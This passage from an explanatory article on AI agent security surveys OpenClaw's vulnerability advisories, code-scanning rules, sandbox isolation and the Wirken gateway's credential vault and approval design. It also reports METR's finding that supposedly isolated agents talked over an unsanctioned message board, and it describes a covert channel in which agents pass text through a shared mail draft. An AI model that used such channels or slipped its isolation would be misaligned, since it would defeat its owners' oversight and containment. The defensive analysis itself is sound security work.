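To find out how common such mistakes are, the researchers collected OpenClaw's 602 published security advisories from 31 January to 15 May 2026 and recovered the vulnerable code for 446. The largest group, 77 advisories, concerned authorization bypasses. Another 31 let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, and 30 let an attacker inject commands. The maintainers or GitHub's reviewers had rated 146 of the 446 flaws as high or critical. These figures cover one heavily scrutinized product, so they don't show that OpenClaw is worse than its competitors.

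Zhang and colleagues then used the older advisories to write search rules for typical mistakes in agents, and tested the rules on 217 newer advisories. The rules raised detection from 21.7% to 66.8% with one standard code scanner and from 13.8% to 75.1% with another. The study counted a flaw as detected if the scanner reported anything, even an unrelated problem, in a file that the fix later changed. This probably inflates the results, because most reports were false alarms. When the researchers checked 50 warnings about OpenClaw's current code by hand, only six were real problems. The rules can direct a reviewer to suspicious files, but agents still need a boundary that contains the flaws the rules miss.

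### Isolation

Isolation provides such a boundary by limiting what an agent can reach, regardless of what it has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an ordinary program. A separate component that the agent cannot change or bypass should check every request against fixed rules.

Many agents can already run in a sandbox. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reports that Claude Code and OpenClaw offer one, but that users have to turn it on. OpenClaw's documentation warns that its sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary".

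In response to the common objection that sufficiently capable agents will find a way out, the position paper argues that known escapes resulted from incomplete isolation, and that developers can analyse and tighten explicit rules in a way they can't with a model's behaviour. This supports building better boundaries, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one that agents can't escape. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated over an unsanctioned message board, so securing the approved channel doesn't ensure that agents will use only that channel.

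Any service that two agents can both write to is a possible channel between them. On the laptop, the browsing agent could leave text in a draft at the mail service, and the coding agent could read it there, even if the owner had blocked every direct connection between them. GitHub, for example, runs the agents in its Agentic Workflows product in separate containers behind a firewall, but explicitly excludes covert channels like this one from the threats that the design addresses.

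Pogorelec (2026), in *Wirken*, describes an open-source gateway that assumes an attacker can turn any agent against its owner. Wirken connects agents to messaging services such as Signal, Slack and WhatsApp, and isolates several parts of the system:

- Each messaging service has its own process, which holds only the credentials for that service.
- An encrypted vault stores the credentials. According to Wirken's documentation, the gateway adds them when it contacts a service or an MCP tool, so neither the agent nor the model ever receives them.
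- Shell commands run in a temporary container without network access. If the container isn't available, Wirken refuses to run the command.
- The agent can read freely. Wirken asks for approval the first time the agent wants to change something, and every time it wants to delete data, install software or use credentials.

In the `ping` attack, the container would have kept the stolen keys on the machine. The vault prevents an agent from revealing a password, but the agent can still ask Wirken to use that password to send a message, as the coding agent does with the mail service.

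The Wirken project acknowledges several remaining weaknesses. The model client and the MCP servers that Wirken starts make their own connections to the internet, so a malicious MCP server could send out whatever the agent gives it. Wirken flags suspected prompt injections but doesn't block them. The agents share the gateway's memory space, so they lack the separation that the messaging processes have.

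In a shared chat channel, Wirken also applies one person's approval of a change to every other sender until the approval expires. This is a form of caller identity confusion.
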